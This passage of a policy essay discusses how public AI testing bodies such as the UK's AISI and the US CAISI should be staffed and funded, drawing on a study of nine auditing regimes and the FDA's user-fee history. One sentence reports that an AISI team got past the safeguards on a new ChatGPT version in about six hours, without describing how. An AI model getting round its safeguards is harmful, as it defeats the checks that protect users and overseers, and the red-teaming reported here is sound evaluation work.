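Many of AISI's senior people used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led a governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As with private assessors, banning such hires entirely would leave few candidates, but AISI should publish these people's financial interests and keep them away from decisions about recent employers. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives AISI influence but makes it harder to separate from the government of the day.

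### How large a public body would need to be

Stein and colleagues, in their study of nine auditing regimes, looked at why some industries rely on public auditors and others mostly on private ones. The nine include aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear power stations. Public bodies tend to do more of the work where four conditions hold:

- a failure could badly hurt people outside the company;
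- experts don't yet understand the risks well;
- it is expensive to verify what the company says;
- the evidence is sensitive.

Public bodies are more involved in certification where a few companies dominate the market, partly because there are fewer products to check. In American aviation, officials help write the rules, collect evidence and judge it. Private testers do most of this work for radio devices, which are numerous, well understood and much less dangerous, under government supervision.

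Frontier AI meets the four conditions for some checks but not others, so Stein and colleagues would divide the work between public bodies and private firms. Public staff, or experts they appoint, would run tests that need deeper access than a customer has or that could reveal how to build a weapon. Private firms under public supervision could check a developer's management and security, and run standard tests on the public version of a model. Under this division, a government laboratory would run the Zero Energy tests, and a supervised private firm could certify Anthropic's management system.

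To estimate how many people an AI regulator would need, Stein and colleagues counted the public staff in each regime and adjusted for industry size. They assumed the American AI industry had $25bn in revenue, the figure for 2024.

| Regime | Public staff | Adjusted to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity in nuclear power | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
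| Cybersecurity in the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

By one estimate, a public body in the US or the EU might need hundreds of people, since assessing a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors. In aviation and medical devices, 70% to 90% of the staff are technical specialists.

These figures are rough, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate from nuclear power multiplies 40 people by more than 30, so a small error in the original count would make a large difference. AI revenue has grown since 2024, but the number of models to test may not have grown at the same rate.

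More fundamentally, the study describes how these industries are checked today, not which arrangement works best. A public body with hundreds of staff can still leave too much of the checking to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration had the most staff of any body in the table, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

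### Pay and computing

AISI's number of technical staff is near the bottom of the range that Stein and colleagues suggest, and CAISI is well below that range. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's $10m would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, which would pay for 80 people on the same assumption. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100m, enough for 400. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew one that would have lifted a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would only authorise the $20m, and Congress would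 still have to provide the money each year. A multi-year budget would commit the money in advance, so that CAISI couldn't lose its staff one year because of an unpopular report the year before.

Donors promised METR about $71m in six months, seven times what CAISI gets in a year. A developer that only just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would spend an average of $3.3bn a year on AI, more than 300 times CAISI's budget.

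No government will match the salaries at a frontier AI developer. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and an experienced researcher at such a company can earn several times that. Some people take the lower salary anyway. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI's ability to recruit such people suggests that interesting work and early access to models can partly make up for the lower pay. AISI may not keep them, though, and a scientist who expects to apply to OpenAI in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

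Computing costs are a fairly small obstacle for public bodies, at least for tests like Zero Energy. AISI's median cost per run for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so 12 runs at that price would cost about $2,000. Building a realistic network and working out what the model did took skilled people much longer. Other tests need more computing, particularly those that involve retraining a model, but a public body doesn't need a developer's budget to test the developer's models.

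### User fees at the Food and Drug Administration

A user fee makes companies pay for the public body that regulates them. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. By the late 1980s its reviews were so slow that AIDS patients and drug companies were protesting. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, on condition that the money went towards faster reviews. The FDA used the fees to hire several hundred more reviewers.

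The FDA now aims to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within about ten months and 90% of urgent ones within about six. The fee for a full application is more than $4m, though a small company can usually have its first one waived. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human medicines.

A drug company has much less power over the FDA than a developer has over an assessor it pays, though the two arrangements look similar. The company can't sell the drug without approval or take its application to a more lenient agency. It doesn't choose the reviewers, and it pays the same fee whether or not they approve the drug. In the renewal example, an assessor could lose the developer's business by honestly reporting a failure, whereas a drug company has to keep going to the FDA if it wants to sell in the US. Voluntary payments, such as a developer's gifts to a testing institute,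 don't provide this protection, because the developer can stop giving after a bad report.

The reviews did become faster. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported in 2002 that the typical approval time for a new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Fees, extra staff and deadlines were introduced together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

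The evidence on safety is mixed. The same report found that the FDA had withdrawn a somewhat larger share of drugs for safety reasons since the fees began, though the size of the difference depended on the years compared. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before an FDA deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, so the size of that effect is uncertain. But the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that the drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

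If Carpenter's team is right, the deadline did more harm than the source of the money. That matters for the American review of AI models, which lasts at most 30 days. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market, but under the president's order a developer can go ahead after 30 days even if the reviewers have found something they don't yet understand.

Drug companies have some influence as a group. The FDA's power to charge fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers. For the first ten years, the bargain also barred the agency from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. Patients needed that monitoring, but it did nothing to bring new products to market sooner. Congress later relaxed the limit, and since 2007 it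 has required the FDA to publish minutes of its negotiations with the industry.

### A compulsory charge for AI testing

Stein and colleagues recommend paying for public testing with a mixture of taxes and industry fees. If six developers each spent $3.3bn a year on AI, a 0.5% charge on that spending would raise about $100m for CAISI, which is the amount Obernolte proposed and ten times what the centre gets now.

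The charge should depend on a developer's yearly spending, not on the number of models it submits, because a fee for each model would encourage developers to describe major releases as minor updates.

The law should also set the rate without an expiry date, so that six companies couldn't bargain over the testers' jobs every five years as drug companies can. Congress would then have fewer occasions to correct a badly designed charge, but it could still amend the law. Taxes should cover enough of the budget to keep a core staff employed if the industry shrank or won a cut in the rate.

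A charge paid directly to the testing body would also make it less dependent on yearly budget negotiations in Congress. But it wouldn't stop a president from dismissing the director or keeping a report secret. To prevent that, the law that provides the funding would also have to require the body to publish its reports and place it legally outside the president's control.
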